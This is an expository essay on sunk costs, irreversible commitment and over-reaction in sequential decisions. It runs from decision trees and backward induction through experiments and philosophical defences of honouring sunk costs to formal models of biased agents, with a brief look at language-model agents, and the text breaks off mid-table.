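# Sunk costs, irreversibility and over-reaction in sequential decisions by AI agents

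## Costs, commitments and shocks in a series of decisions

In a sequential decision, each choice affects the situation in which the agent makes the next. Economists, philosophers and control engineers study, among other things, how agents go wrong in such decisions. An agent can let past spending sway it, make an irreversible move too early, or treat a temporary disturbance as permanent. Suppose an agent buys supplies for a firm, and its usual supplier adds a surcharge two weeks in a row. Nobody knows how long the surcharge will last. Each week the agent can pay it or buy equipment that lets the firm do without the supplier. The firm would pay for the equipment in instalments, which it could not cancel after signing.

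If the agent pays this week, it faces the same choice next week with one more week's evidence about the surcharge. If it signs, it no longer has that choice, and the firm owes the instalments whether or not the surcharge persists. Decision theorists draw such a problem as a tree, with branches running from one choice point to later ones and new evidence often arriving in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* contrasts this tree with the usual table of acts and states. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does at every choice point it can reach. "Pay this week" is an action, while "Pay for now, and sign if the surcharge is still there at the end of the season" is a policy. The optimal policy gives the best expected result in every situation the agent can reach.

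A series of choices can serve an agent badly even when each choice looks sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that passes a current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every step looks worth taking, and he ends up in excruciating pain. The purchasing agent has an easier problem because its costs are sums of money, which it can add up. But it can make a similar mistake. One more week's surcharge will usually cost less than the equipment, so an agent that compares only those two amounts never signs, however long the surcharge lasts.

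### Which costs count

A sunk cost is a cost that the agent has already incurred and that no available choice can recover. An avoidable cost is one that the agent can escape by making some available choice. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Costs That Do Not Matter for Decision Making* illustrates the difference with a restaurant. An owner who closes down can recover some of the ovens' cost by selling them to another restaurant. But an owner who has signed a long lease and cannot sublet owes the rent whether or not the restaurant closes, so the rent is sunk, even though most of the payments are still in the future.

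The instalments work like that lease. Until the firm signs, it can avoid the whole sum, so the sum belongs in the comparison. Once the firm signs, the sum is sunk, except for whatever the firm could get by reselling the equipment. Resale value depends on how specialised the equipment is. For example, few other owners would want the booths in the textbook's restaurant, which are shaped like the inside of a spaceship. Whether a payment is sunk therefore depends on whether any choice still open would change it, not on when it is due.

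Sunk costs do not affect the comparison between options because they add the same amount to each total. Macmillan gives the example of a company that has spent $300 million, none of it recoverable, on a factory that needs another $50 million and six months to finish. The company then learns that it could build a different, equally good factory in the same six months for $40 million. It should abandon the first factory, because its total spending would then be $340 million instead of $350 million. The $10 million difference would be the same however much the company had already spent.

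Switching costs are easy to confuse with sunk costs. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) describes them as arising when a buyer purchases repeatedly and finds it costly to change sellers, as with closing a bank account or learning a new software package. The buyer has made an investment specific to the current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. If a firm trained its staff to handle its current supplier's goods, the cost of that training is sunk. Retraining them for a new supplier's goods is a switching cost, which the firm avoids by staying, so it counts in full. The two amounts may well be equal. An agent that justifies staying by saying "we have already trained everybody" could mean either cost, but only the cost of retraining is a reason to stay.

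An irreversible action is one that the agent cannot undo, or can undo only at a cost large enough to matter to the choice. Signing for the equipment is irreversible, whereas paying a single week's surcharge commits the firm to nothing further. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) links irreversibility to sunk costs. Most investment is largely irreversible because the firm cannot disinvest, which makes the expenditure a sunk cost. Most investment can also be delayed while the firm learns about prices and markets. The agent should therefore give the instalments full weight before signing and none afterwards. It also has reason to hesitate before signing, because waiting has a calculable option value, which is the value of being able to choose later with more information.

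The surcharge is a shock, and in the second week the agent can't tell from the bill whether it is transient or lasting. If a shortage up the supply chain caused it, it might end in a month. But as Klemperer points out, a seller whose customers find it costly to leave has a motive to keep its prices high, and a surcharge with that cause might not go away. The agent learns which it is mostly by waiting. Even a transient shock can have a permanent effect if the agent responds with an irreversible action, because the instalments continue after the surcharge ends. Economists call an effect that outlasts its cause hysteresis.

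### Solving the last choice first

The standard way to find an optimal policy is backward induction, which solves the last choice first and then uses its value to solve the one before. A simpler example than the surcharge problem illustrates the method. An agent can pay 4 to run a trial of a new product, and half of all trials go well. After seeing the result, it can spend 6 more to launch the product or stop. A launch brings in 16 after a good trial and 2 after a bad one. Stopping brings in nothing.

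The agent can work backward from the launch decision. After a good trial, launching is worth 16 − 6 = 10, which beats stopping at 0. After a bad one, launching is worth 2 − 6 = −4, so the agent should stop and get 0. Using the value of the best option in each case, running the trial is worth −4 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 1, and skipping it is worth 0. The optimal policy is to run the trial and launch only if it goes well.

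| Situation | Action | Expected value from here on | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | Run it | 1 | 0 |
| Before the trial | Skip it | 0 | 1 |
| After a good trial | Launch | 10 | 0 |
| After a good trial | Stop | 0 | 10 |
| After a bad trial | Launch | −4 | 4 |
| After a bad trial | Stop | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives each action's regret, which is the expected value the agent loses by taking that action instead of following the optimal policy. It doesn't depend on how the action turns out. An agent that runs the trial and gets a bad result has lost 4, but its regret is still zero because running the trial was the best choice given what it knew.

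For longer trees the same procedure has a compact form, the Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of being in situation s and choosing well from then on, r(s, a) is the immediate gain or loss from action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to situation s′. The sum runs over all the situations that could come next. The regret of an action is V(s) minus the quantity in the brackets for that action. The fee of 4 does not appear in the calculation for the second choice because the calculation includes only what can still happen. Past spending affects the result only if it has changed the situation the agent is now in.

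Backward induction requires the agent to predict its own later choices correctly. Suppose that once it has paid for the trial, it cannot bring itself to drop the product and launches it whatever the result. The trial is then worth −4 + ½ × 10 + ½ × (−4) = −1. A naive chooser, in the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, assumes that it will be able to follow any path through the tree, so it expects to gain 1, runs the trial, and loses 1 on average. A sophisticated chooser foresees its own weakness, declines the trial and gets 0. Ulysses, the old example of a sophisticated chooser, knows that the sirens' song will change what he wants, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Some philosophers defend a resolute chooser, who in suitable circumstances sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. It is hard to say what that means if sticking to the plan requires choosing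 against one's preferences at the time. The calculations here assume sophisticated choice.

### Three different errors

Each of the errors from the opening distorts a different part of this calculation. An agent with a sunk-cost bias counts what it has already spent, which belongs in no branch of the tree, and so continues when the future costs and benefits favour stopping. For example, an agent that launches after a bad trial so as not to "waste" the 4 loses another 4 in expectation.

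Premature commitment means taking an irreversible action when waiting has the higher expected value. An agent can make this mistake even when it accounts for costs correctly and has a reasonable forecast. For example, signing a contract for equipment now may be better than paying a surcharge forever, but paying the surcharge for a few weeks and then deciding may be better still. An agent that signs after comparing only the first two options has left the later decision out of its decision tree.

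An agent can draw the decision tree correctly and ignore sunk costs, but still assign the wrong probabilities to the branches. It over-reacts if its forecast or action responds to news more than the optimal one would, for example if it concludes after two weeks of a surcharge that the surcharge is permanent. The opposite mistake is to treat a lasting surcharge as temporary and keep paying it long after the agent should have bought the equipment.

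The errors can follow one another in a single episode. The agent mistakes a temporary surcharge for a permanent one and signs too early. When the surcharge disappears, buying from the old supplier would cost less than running the equipment, but the agent keeps the equipment running because of what it cost. The errors can also cancel out. An agent that expects the surcharge to last too long, but is also too attached to its old supplier, may still make the right choice. Correcting one error does little to correct the others. For example, telling an agent to ignore past costs will not improve its forecast of the surcharge.

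### One act, several causes

Suppose the agent is still paying the surcharge after many weeks. It may be right to do so, because switching would cost more than the surcharges it expects to pay, or because another week's information is worth the surcharge. It may instead be counting old training costs, or expecting the surcharge to end next week despite the evidence, or it may not have noticed that the equipment is for sale. Someone who sees only the payments cannot tell which of these reasons applies. Escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing course of action after bad results) and perseveration (keeping to a choice after evidence that it has stopped working) are common labels for conduct, but they do not identify its cause.

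Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms stay in business for long periods while absorbing operating losses. This looks like stubbornness, but he argues that a great deal of inertia is optimal when the future is uncertain and decisions unfold over time. Macmillan uses the film *Waterworld* to give a simpler example that doesn't depend on uncertainty. Late in production, Universal Studios faced total costs of about $175 million against expected revenue of $150 million, but $140 million of the cost was already sunk. Finishing the film would cost another $35 million and bring in $150 million, leaving the studio $115 million better off than if it stopped. An outsider would have suspected a sunk-cost bias, but on these figures the studio was right to finish because the expected revenue exceeded the remaining cost.

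*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) formalizes the problem of inferring an agent's preferences from its actions. It describes an agent by its beliefs, preferences, discounting of the future, method of planning, and the amount of random noise in its choices. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a description given some observed actions is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that such an agent would take those actions. Several quite different descriptions can fit the same actions well. In one example, a diner takes a long way round to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt her, or she may have wanted the noodle shop on the way and not known that it was closed. In another, a diner eats doughnuts on two occasions out of three, and the model still assigns a probability of 0.59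 to the diner preferring the café, because temptation explains the pattern better than a taste for doughnuts does. If the model leaves out temptation, the same three meals make a preference for doughnuts more probable.

An experimenter can test whether past spending affects a choice by changing only the amount already spent and keeping every future cost, benefit and probability the same. Any systematic change in the choice must then come from the past spending. Keeping the probabilities the same takes some care, because past failures are also evidence about the chance of future success.

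The question now matters in practice for language-model agents, which are language models that act repeatedly through tools or a simulated environment and see the results. They carry out long tasks, and the record of their earlier work usually stays in the text that the model reads before each new step. They cannot undo some of their actions, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested the effect of the record by planting ten steps of dead-end searching in an agent's history and comparing the results with those from a neutral history of the same shape and length. Across nine models, the dead-end history lowered the rate at which agents changed strategy by 0 to 63.5 percentage points, whereas *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports no sunk-cost effect in short written scenarios.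 The cause is partly unclear even where the effect was larger. When Xiao and Yu described identical work as somebody else's, they detected no difference in switching, which counts against the idea that the agents were protecting an investment of their own.

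## When money already spent should affect a choice

As the example of the two factories showed, a sunk cost cancels when an agent compares its options. Writing out the subtraction makes it clear what the rule assumes. Let S be the amount the agent has already spent, and let F(a) be the net value of everything that will follow if it now takes option a. The difference between option a and a rival option b is then

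[F(a) − S] − [F(b) − S] = F(a) − F(b)

This assumes that F(a) and F(b) do not depend on S, but the definition of a sunk cost does not guarantee this. An agent that has spent more may have learned more, have less money left, or have less work left to do. When there is a good reason to consider past spending, it is usually that S has changed F.

### Snowstorms, theatre tickets and a bad aeroplane

The economist Richard Thaler argued in *Toward a positive theory of consumer choice* (1980) that consumers often consider sunk costs when they shouldn't. In his Nobel lecture, *From Cashews to Nudges* (2018), he recalls skipping a game with a friend because of a snowstorm. The friend remarked that they would have gone if they had paid full price for the tickets. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, adapt the story to a man who won his ticket in a radio contest and a friend who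 paid $12. The winner would rather stay in, but the friend wants to go so as not to waste the $12, which he will not get back either way.

Thaler explained the friend's behaviour with prospect theory, a descriptive theory by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In this theory people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that a loss of x dollars hurts by √x. The storm is as bad as losing $4, so it hurts by 2, and the game gives a pleasure of 2. The man with the free ticket is therefore indifferent between going and staying home. His friend still feels the $12 as a loss, so he ends up at −√12, or about −3.5, if he stays home and at 2 − √(12 + 4) = −2 if he goes. He goes because the storm hurts less when it adds to a loss he already feels. If he had written off the $12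 and judged outcomes from there, he would be indifferent too.

Arkes and Blumer also tested the effect on real customers, the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets for the Ohio University Theater's 1982–83 season. After each customer asked for one, the seller charged $15, $13 or $8, in an order the researchers had randomised beforehand, and explained the discounts as a promotion. The researchers left out six people who were buying as couples, then counted colour-coded ticket stubs at ten plays.

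| Price paid | Customers | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 (normal price) | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

The customers who paid full price used more tickets in the first half of the season than those who got a discount. Prices were assigned at random, so the three groups should have had the same reasons to attend. The evidence is fairly thin, though. The two first-half comparisons were significant at the 5% level only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and the groups did not differ significantly in the second half. A $2 discount was also associated with about the same drop in attendance as a $7 discount, which is odd if attendance depends on the amount spent.

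The questionnaires in the same paper gave much larger effects, but they are harder to interpret. In one, students imagined running an airline company that had nearly finished a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the $10 million budget. Another group read that the company had not started and could build the plane for $1 million, and only 10 of 60 said yes. Arkes and Blumer realised that a $1 million plane might sound like a worse plane, so they ran the second version again at $10 million. Again 10 of 60 said yes, but the company now had ten times as much left to pay as in the nearly finished case. Neither comparison therefore isolates the effect of past spending.

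Arkes and Blumer also asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those with the nearly finished project gave 41% on average, and those with the unstarted one gave 34%, so some of the first group may have continued because they were more hopeful. Arkes and Hutzel tested this in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect* by telling half their participants the precise probability of success. Those participants still showed the effect, so it does not depend on overestimating the chance of success.

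### How past spending changes what lies ahead

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that people can rationally let sunk costs affect their behaviour in a broad range of situations, because past spending carries information, people care about their reputations, and their money and time are limited.

Perhaps the easiest effect of past spending to underestimate is the information it provides. Suppose a firm knows that a missing contract is equally likely to be in any of ten archive boxes. Searching a box costs $1,000 and the contract is worth $5,000. With n boxes left, the firm must search (n + 1)/2 of them on average to find the contract. The expected cost at the start is $5,500, so the search is not worth beginning. But if the firm has already searched two boxes in vain, the expected cost of finishing is $4,500, and it should carry on. McAfee and colleagues have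 a similar model, in which a large investment that has not yet completed a project is a sign that little remains to be done.

The failed searches matter here because they ruled out two boxes. The firm would have just as good a reason to continue if a clerk had searched the same boxes for free. Past failure can also be a reason to stop. In a survey of petroleum geologists by Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990), support for continuing an exploration project fell as the number of dry wells rose. A dry well may mean the whole field is poor, whereas an empty box makes the other boxes more likely to hold the contract.

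Past spending also leaves the agent with less money, which can rule out better options. Suppose a firm starts with $10 million and spends some of it on a project that would now cost $3 million to finish and return $8 million. It then learns of another project that would cost $5 million and return $12 million, and it has time for only one of them. If it has spent $5 million so far, it can afford to switch and should, because it would gain $7 million instead of $5 million. If it has spent $7 million and cannot borrow, it should finish the old project, but only because it can no longer afford the new one.

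An agent may reasonably become more cautious as its money runs down, even if it can still afford every option. Suppose a person values final wealth by its logarithm, a standard way to represent a given loss mattering more to someone poorer. With $100, this person should accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, because 112 × 90 = 10,080, which is more than 100 × 100 = 10,000. After spending $50, the same person should refuse the bet, because 62 × 40 = 2,480, which is less than 50 × 50 = 2,500. The subtraction at the start of the section assumed that values add up, which is not true for risky choices by an agent whose attitude to risk depends on its wealth.

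If past work has made a project cheaper to finish, the saving counts in full, as it did for *Waterworld*. Damage to a reputation also counts in full. A manager who cancels a project may have to admit that starting it was a mistake, and may lose the next promotion as a result. That loss is still in the future and the manager can avoid it by continuing, so it belongs in F. But the firm's owners may not share this reason to continue. If cancelling would save them $2 million, the manager's promotion may not be worth that much to them.

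Brian Weatherson (2004), in the post *Sunk Costs*, is less impressed by the reputational argument. He compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one may win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. This can work, but a small change in circumstances can make it a very bad strategy. In a comment on the post, John Quiggin suggests that such costs only appear to be sunk, because they are investments in a reputation that the agent still has.

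### When the agent has forgotten its reasons

*Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) shows that an agent should consider what it paid to start a project when deciding whether to finish it, if it remembers that amount but not why it thought the project worthwhile. In the model, an investor first sees a project's value X and the cost c₁ of starting it. If the investor starts, it later learns the cost c₂ of finishing. An investor that remembers X should finish whenever c₂ is no more than X, regardless of c₁. An investor that has forgotten X should finish whenever c₂ is no more than the average value of the projects it would have started at c₁. If starting cost and value are unrelated across all available projects, that average rises with c₁, because the investor requires a higher value to start a project when starting is expensive.

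In the version Baliga and Ely used for an experiment, a project is worth 7 or 12, starting it costs 1 or 6, and finishing it costs 1 or 10. The two possible values of each amount are equally likely, and the three amounts are drawn independently. If starting costs 6, an investor should reject a project worth 7, which would at best break even (7 − 6 − 1 = 0). The investor should accept a project worth 12, which yields 12 − 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 on average if the investor always finishes. If starting costs 1, the investor should accept both.

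Suppose the investor comes back later, has forgotten the project's value, and finds that finishing will cost 10. If it reads in its records that it paid 6, the project must be worth 12. If it paid 1, the project could be worth either amount, and the average is 9.5.

| What the investor knows | Expected value of the project | Gain from finishing at a cost of 10 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It paid 6, and has forgotten the value | 12 | 2 | Finish |
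| It paid 1, and has forgotten the value | 9.5 | −0.5 | Stop |
| The value is 12, whatever it paid | 12 | 2 | Finish |
| The value is 7, whatever it paid | 7 | −3 | Stop |

The larger outlay is a good reason for the forgetful investor to finish, because the investor is using its own past choice as evidence, as a new manager might use a predecessor's. It has no attachment to the money. Baliga and Ely mention Lou Gerstner, who took over IBM in 1993 and kept to his much-criticised predecessor's restructuring plan. They interpret the plan as preserving information that Gerstner no longer had directly. This reasoning no longer applies once somebody finds the original forecast. And if projects that are expensive to start also tend to be expensive to run, a high starting cost suggests lower profits, so the investor may have reason to give up sooner after paying more.

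Baliga and Ely tested the model on 100 MBA students. Each student first decided whether to start each of 20 projects, then went back to finish or abandon the ones they had started. For each one, the screen showed what they had paid and two numbers, one of which was the project's value. The student knew the value if the two numbers matched, but otherwise had to remember which was right, and this was difficult after 20 projects.

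The students who knew that a project was worth 12 should always have finished it when finishing cost 10. They did so 90% of the time after paying 1 but only 58% of the time after paying 6, which is the reverse of the usual sunk-cost bias. One would expect this if some students added the two costs together, since 1 + 10 is less than 12 and 6 + 10 is more. When the students had to rely on memory, the pattern reversed, and they finished 34% of the time after paying 1 and 43% after paying 6. That 9-point gap was not statistically significant by itself, but the 41-point swing between the two conditions was.

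The results only partly support the theory. It predicts no bias among people who know the value, but these students showed one. To explain it, Baliga and Ely have to suggest that the students carried over a habit from situations where a high early cost is a sign of more to come. The theory also predicts that all the forgetful students who had paid 6 would finish, but fewer than half did. Still, the experiment makes it hard to assume that people generally keep spending because of what they have already spent. Baliga and Ely also cite a lottery-ticket experiment by Phillips, Battalio and Kogut (1991), in which the effect almost disappeared once subjects could clearly see that the cost was sunk.

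In the same example, an observer could find a bias that isn't there. Suppose every investor remembers the value and chooses perfectly. If finishing costs 10, everyone who paid 6 will finish, because they started only projects worth 12. Half of those who paid 1 will have projects worth 7 and will stop. An observer who doesn't know the values will see completion rates of 100% and 50% and may conclude that investors are finishing projects because of what they have already spent. The theatre experiment largely avoids this problem because the customers had asked for season tickets before some of them were randomly given a lower price.

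### Wanting the past to have been worthwhile

Some philosophers defend honouring sunk costs even when the spending carries no information and has no effect on money or remaining work. *Interrogating the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Story, 2022) describes such a case, in which someone has bought a non-refundable $400 concert ticket and knows that an evening at home would be better. Many people in that position would still go to the concert.

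Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), argued that the tendency to honor sunk costs can be useful. Doody's *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (2020) illustrates this with a gym membership. A person who knows that she will be lazy next month, and that she hates to waste money, can make herself exercise by buying an expensive membership now. She is a sophisticated chooser in the previous section's sense, and the membership fee binds her as the ropes bound Ulysses. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) adds that people who know they will follow through on their commitments will make them more carefully.

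This gives her a good reason to buy the membership, and perhaps to be glad she dislikes waste, but it does not follow that she has a reason to go to the gym when going would do her no good. Doody notes that David Ramsay Steele (1996) criticised Nozick largely on the ground that the benefit comes from having the tendency, and the individual act may have nothing to recommend it. If skipping today would weaken her habit of exercising, she does have a reason to go, but that reason is to avoid a future cost. Weatherson distinguishes choosing a plan and sticking to it through a decision tree, which a number of philosophers recommend, from appealing to sunk costs at a later choice point, which few recommend. The same tendency that gets her to the gym on a lazy day may also keep her in a failing business.

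Thomas Kelly's defence of honouring sunk costs, in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), concerns the act itself. He considers a case where other people have made great sacrifices for a valuable project that they can no longer complete. In a passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, Kelly observes that one might want those sacrifices not to have been in vain, and that one can sometimes decide whether they were. Someone who finishes the project "redeems" the earlier efforts by making them lead to something, even though the sacrifices can't be undone.

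The best reply accepts nearly all of this. A person who wants past sacrifices to lead to something has that preference now. Finishing the project may satisfy it and abandoning the project will not, so the preference adds something to F(a) that it does not add to F(b), and this does not cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The standard rule allows this, because it does not restrict what an agent may want and implies only that a cost common to every option cannot favour one of them. *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* makes a similar distinction, holding that caring about sunk costs is irrational but that a past investment is not sunk while its significance can still change.

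A preference for redeeming past sacrifices can still make an agent continue when it should stop. Suppose success is worth 10 in itself, and the next attempt costs 8 and has an even chance of succeeding. The attempt is worth ½ × 10 − 8 = −3, so the agent should stop. If redeeming past sacrifices adds 8 to the value of success, the attempt is worth ½ × 18 − 8 = 1, and the agent should go on. But a failed attempt adds to the sacrifices to be redeemed, so an agent whose desire for redemption grows with its losses will see a stronger case for trying again after every failure, even though the project is no more promising. Weatherson asks for a fuller account of which past actions deserve redeeming. His example is the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing a $5 million hitter long after he had stopped hitting well.

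Doody's defence applies to more ordinary cases. A person who bought a $100 opera ticket feels pressure to use it, but a person who rented an expensive raincoat for a camping trip feels no pressure to wear it in the sun. Doody's explanation is that going to the opera can hide a mistake. Other people can't tell that the ticket-holder no longer feels like going, so if she goes, everything still seems to have gone to plan. Wearing the raincoat when it obviously isn't raining would only draw attention to a rental that turned out to be unnecessary. People want to tell a plausible story in which their choices have turned out well, and Doody thinks this is reasonable because people rely on cooperation and look for partners who are predictable and successful. He suggests that they have come to want such a story for its own sake, much as they like sweet things whether or not they need the calories.

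Doody's comparison is good, but Thaler's account can explain it too, because the opera offers some pleasure to set against the trouble of going out, while wearing a raincoat in the sun offers none. Doody's explanation is also hard to test, since he allows the story's audience to be imaginary or to be the storyteller. Staw found that business students put more money into a failing choice when they felt responsible for it. This fits Doody's account, but Doody acknowledges that such results could have other explanations.

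He also anticipates the objection that someone who goes to the opera to protect a flattering story about themselves isn't really honouring a sunk cost. He grants that if unused tickets exploded, people would have an excellent reason to go that had nothing to do with the price. But he thinks his own case is different, because having spent the money is what makes staying home an admission of failure. If "honouring sunk costs" instead means acting on the bare fact of having paid, with no such further desire, he doubts that anybody ever does it. On either reading there would be no fallacy, because people would either be acting reasonably or not be honouring sunk costs at all.

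The second half of that dilemma is too hasty. Whether anyone acts merely because they have paid is an empirical question, and some of Baliga and Ely's students seem simply to have added up the wrong numbers. If an observer may always invent a preference about the past to fit the behaviour, no behaviour will count as a mistake and the rule becomes impossible to break, a danger Callahan (2013) captures in the title *One Shouldn't Worry About Sunk Costs, or One CAN'T Worry About Sunk Costs?* Offering the person another way to satisfy the supposed preference helps to test it. Story's concertgoer could give the ticket to a neighbour who loves the band. If she wants the $400 to do somebody some good, that should satisfy her, and she can stay home. If she still drags herself to the concert, she must have some other reason for going, or no reason at all.

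Doody concedes that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone whose primary aim is to make as much money as possible. This concession matters for anyone who acts on another's behalf. The purchasing agent in the previous section spends the firm's money for the firm's purposes, and the firm gains nothing from a flattering account of the agent's earlier choices unless suppliers or investors are watching.

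### What a test has to keep the same

A test for sunk-cost bias should vary only past spending. The experimenter must hold constant the evidence about success, the cost of finishing, the money left to spend, the effect of quitting on the subject's reputation and the subject's access to the original reasons for starting. Stating the probability of success isn't enough if finishing costs one group less. The experimenter should also look for excessive quitting as well as excessive persistence, since Baliga and Ely found people giving up because they had paid more.

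The aeroplane questions are easy to repair. Both groups could read that the company owns a plane that is 90% complete, that finishing it will cost $1 million, and that the finished plane has a 34% chance of earning a stated sum. One group would read that the company has spent $9 million on the plane, and the other that it got the unfinished plane free from a firm that was closing down. Both companies would have the same cash in the bank, and nobody would learn who made the decision. The first group might still choose to finish the plane more often because they want to redeem the $9 million. If the instructions make the company's future profit the only goal, that wish doesn't justify the choice, and the difference is a sunk-cost bias.

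## What a sunk-cost bias does over many steps

The previous section ended with a test for sunk-cost bias in a single choice. Over a series of choices, an agent with the same bias can lose nothing, or many times the reward it was pursuing. In two mathematical models, the loss depends largely on whether the agent predicts its own later behaviour. Both models leave out the good reasons for considering past spending, so they treat any influence it has on the agent as a mistake.

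### A penalty for giving up

*Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) represents a project as a set of points connected by one-way arrows that never lead back to an earlier point. The agent receives a reward R if it reaches the target. At each point it can stop, or it can pay that point's cost and move on along a randomly chosen arrow. If it stops before the target, it gets no reward and doesn't recover what it has spent.

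An unbiased agent can find its best policy by backward induction, counting stopping as worth 0. A biased agent counts stopping as a loss of λ times everything it has spent so far, so after spending K, it continues whenever it expects to get at least −λK by continuing. With λ = 1, an agent that has spent $100 counts giving up as losing another $100. This penalty affects the agent's choices but costs it no money, so Kleinberg and colleagues leave it out when they calculate the agent's payoff.

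Biased versions of the naive and sophisticated choosers from the first section differ in what they expect of their later choices. The naive chooser expects to choose without bias from the next decision on, while the sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices correctly but cannot remove the bias.

Suppose the reward is 12 and the first step costs 4. The second step completes the project and is equally likely to cost 2 or 15. The agent learns which only after paying for the first step.

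| Agent | Starts? | If step two costs 2 | If step two costs 15 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Yes | Finishes, +6 | Stops, −4 | +1 |
| Naive, λ = 1 | Yes | Finishes, +6 | Finishes, −7 | −0.5 |
| Sophisticated, λ = 1 | No | | | 0 |

When the second step costs 15, finishing loses the agent a further 3, but stopping feels like losing 4. The naive agent therefore finishes, although at the start it expected to stop in this situation and gain 1 on average. The sophisticated agent knows it would finish, so it doesn't start.

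The bias does no harm here while λ is below 0.75. The penalty for stopping is then less than 3, and both biased agents behave exactly like the unbiased one. At λ = 0.75, the naive agent's average payoff drops from +1 to −0.5.

### How large the losses can be

A naive agent can do much worse than this. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which the agent first gets two tries at the reward, each costing R/2 and succeeding half the time. These are fair bets, and the model assumes that an indifferent agent continues. One time in four both tries fail, and the agent has spent R. It can no longer get the reward, but it can pay λR to take another step. Stopping now would feel like losing the same amount, and the agent believes it can stop after one more step without penalty, so it takes the step. Having spent (1 + λ)R, it will then pay λ(1 + λ)R for the next one, and so on.

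With λ = 1, the agent's total spending doubles at every step, and after ten useless steps it has spent 1,024 times the reward. It succeeds early three times in four, but its average loss is still about 256 times the reward. The loss grows exponentially with the number of steps only because the price of a step does too. If no step could cost more than $100, a twenty-step project could lose the agent at most $2,000.

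A small discount can leave a biased agent worse off. In another of their examples, a slot machine pays $10 one time in three and normally costs $4 a round, so even a biased agent would not begin. The casino cuts the price of the first round to $3, which makes that round worth playing. If a naive agent with λ = 1/3 loses, it will pay $4 for a second round, because stopping feels like losing $1 and the second round loses only 67 cents on average. Counting both rounds, the agent loses 11 cents on average.

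A sophisticated agent never has a negative expected payoff, because it can decline any project it expects to lose on. It does worse than an unbiased agent because it misses opportunities, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the gap in expected payoff is at most λ/(1 + λ) times the reward, which is half the reward when λ = 1.

The proof uses a hypothetical agent that copies the unbiased agent until the unbiased agent stops, then acts as the sophisticated agent would. After spending K, the sophisticated agent continues only if it expects to lose no more than λK by continuing. The copying agent's extra loss is therefore at most λ times the amount the unbiased agent spends, on average, on projects it abandons. In the example, this limit is 1 × ½ × 4 = 2, and the extra loss is 1.5. The sophisticated agent does at least as well as the copying agent, because it stops earlier only when continuing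 would lose money. An unbiased agent with a high expected payoff cannot spend much on abandoned projects, which gives a limit in terms of R alone.

The true worst case is probably milder. If λ is at most 1 and there is only one point between the start and the target, the shortfall is at most 17% of the reward. If each stage of a project either succeeds outright or leads to another stage, the shortfall is at most λR/e, or about 0.37λR. Kleinberg and colleagues suspect that no other kind of project is worse when λ is at most 1, but leave the question open.

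Predicting one's own bias also takes a lot of calculation. An unbiased agent needs only one value for each point, because its past spending doesn't matter, and a naive agent can use the same values. But a sophisticated agent's later choices depend on how much it will have spent by then. If chance decides whether it incurs each of twenty different expenses, it could reach the same point with more than a million different totals. Finding its best policy is #P-hard, which here means at least as hard as counting how many sets of objects would fit in a knapsack, a problem with no known fast general solution. If the costs are small whole numbers, however, the agent can include the running total in its description of each point and work backward as usual.

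### Selling a car while paying to park it

*Sequential Selling with Sunk Cost Bias* (Kawase and Nakayoshi, 2026) models an agent that has T days to sell something, such as a car that it pays to park. Each day the agent sees a price, drawn from a distribution it knows, and either sells or pays a holding cost c to wait another day. On day T it must sell. By day t it has paid c(t − 1) in holding costs, and the bias makes selling that day feel worse by λc(t − 1), so the agent is reluctant to accept a price that doesn't seem to make up for what it has paid.

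Kawase and Nakayoshi use "naive" for a different agent from the one in the earlier model.

| What the agent expects to feel later | Name in Kleinberg and colleagues | Name in Kawase and Nakayoshi |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Naive | Optimistic |
| The same penalty as today, however long it waits | No such agent | Naive |
| A penalty that grows as it spends more | Sophisticated | Sophisticated |

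The optimistic seller can lose the most. Suppose c = 1, λ = 1, and the seller knows all five days' prices in advance.

| Day | Price | Selling today, less the penalty felt | Selling tomorrow, less one day's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 8.4 | Must sell | |

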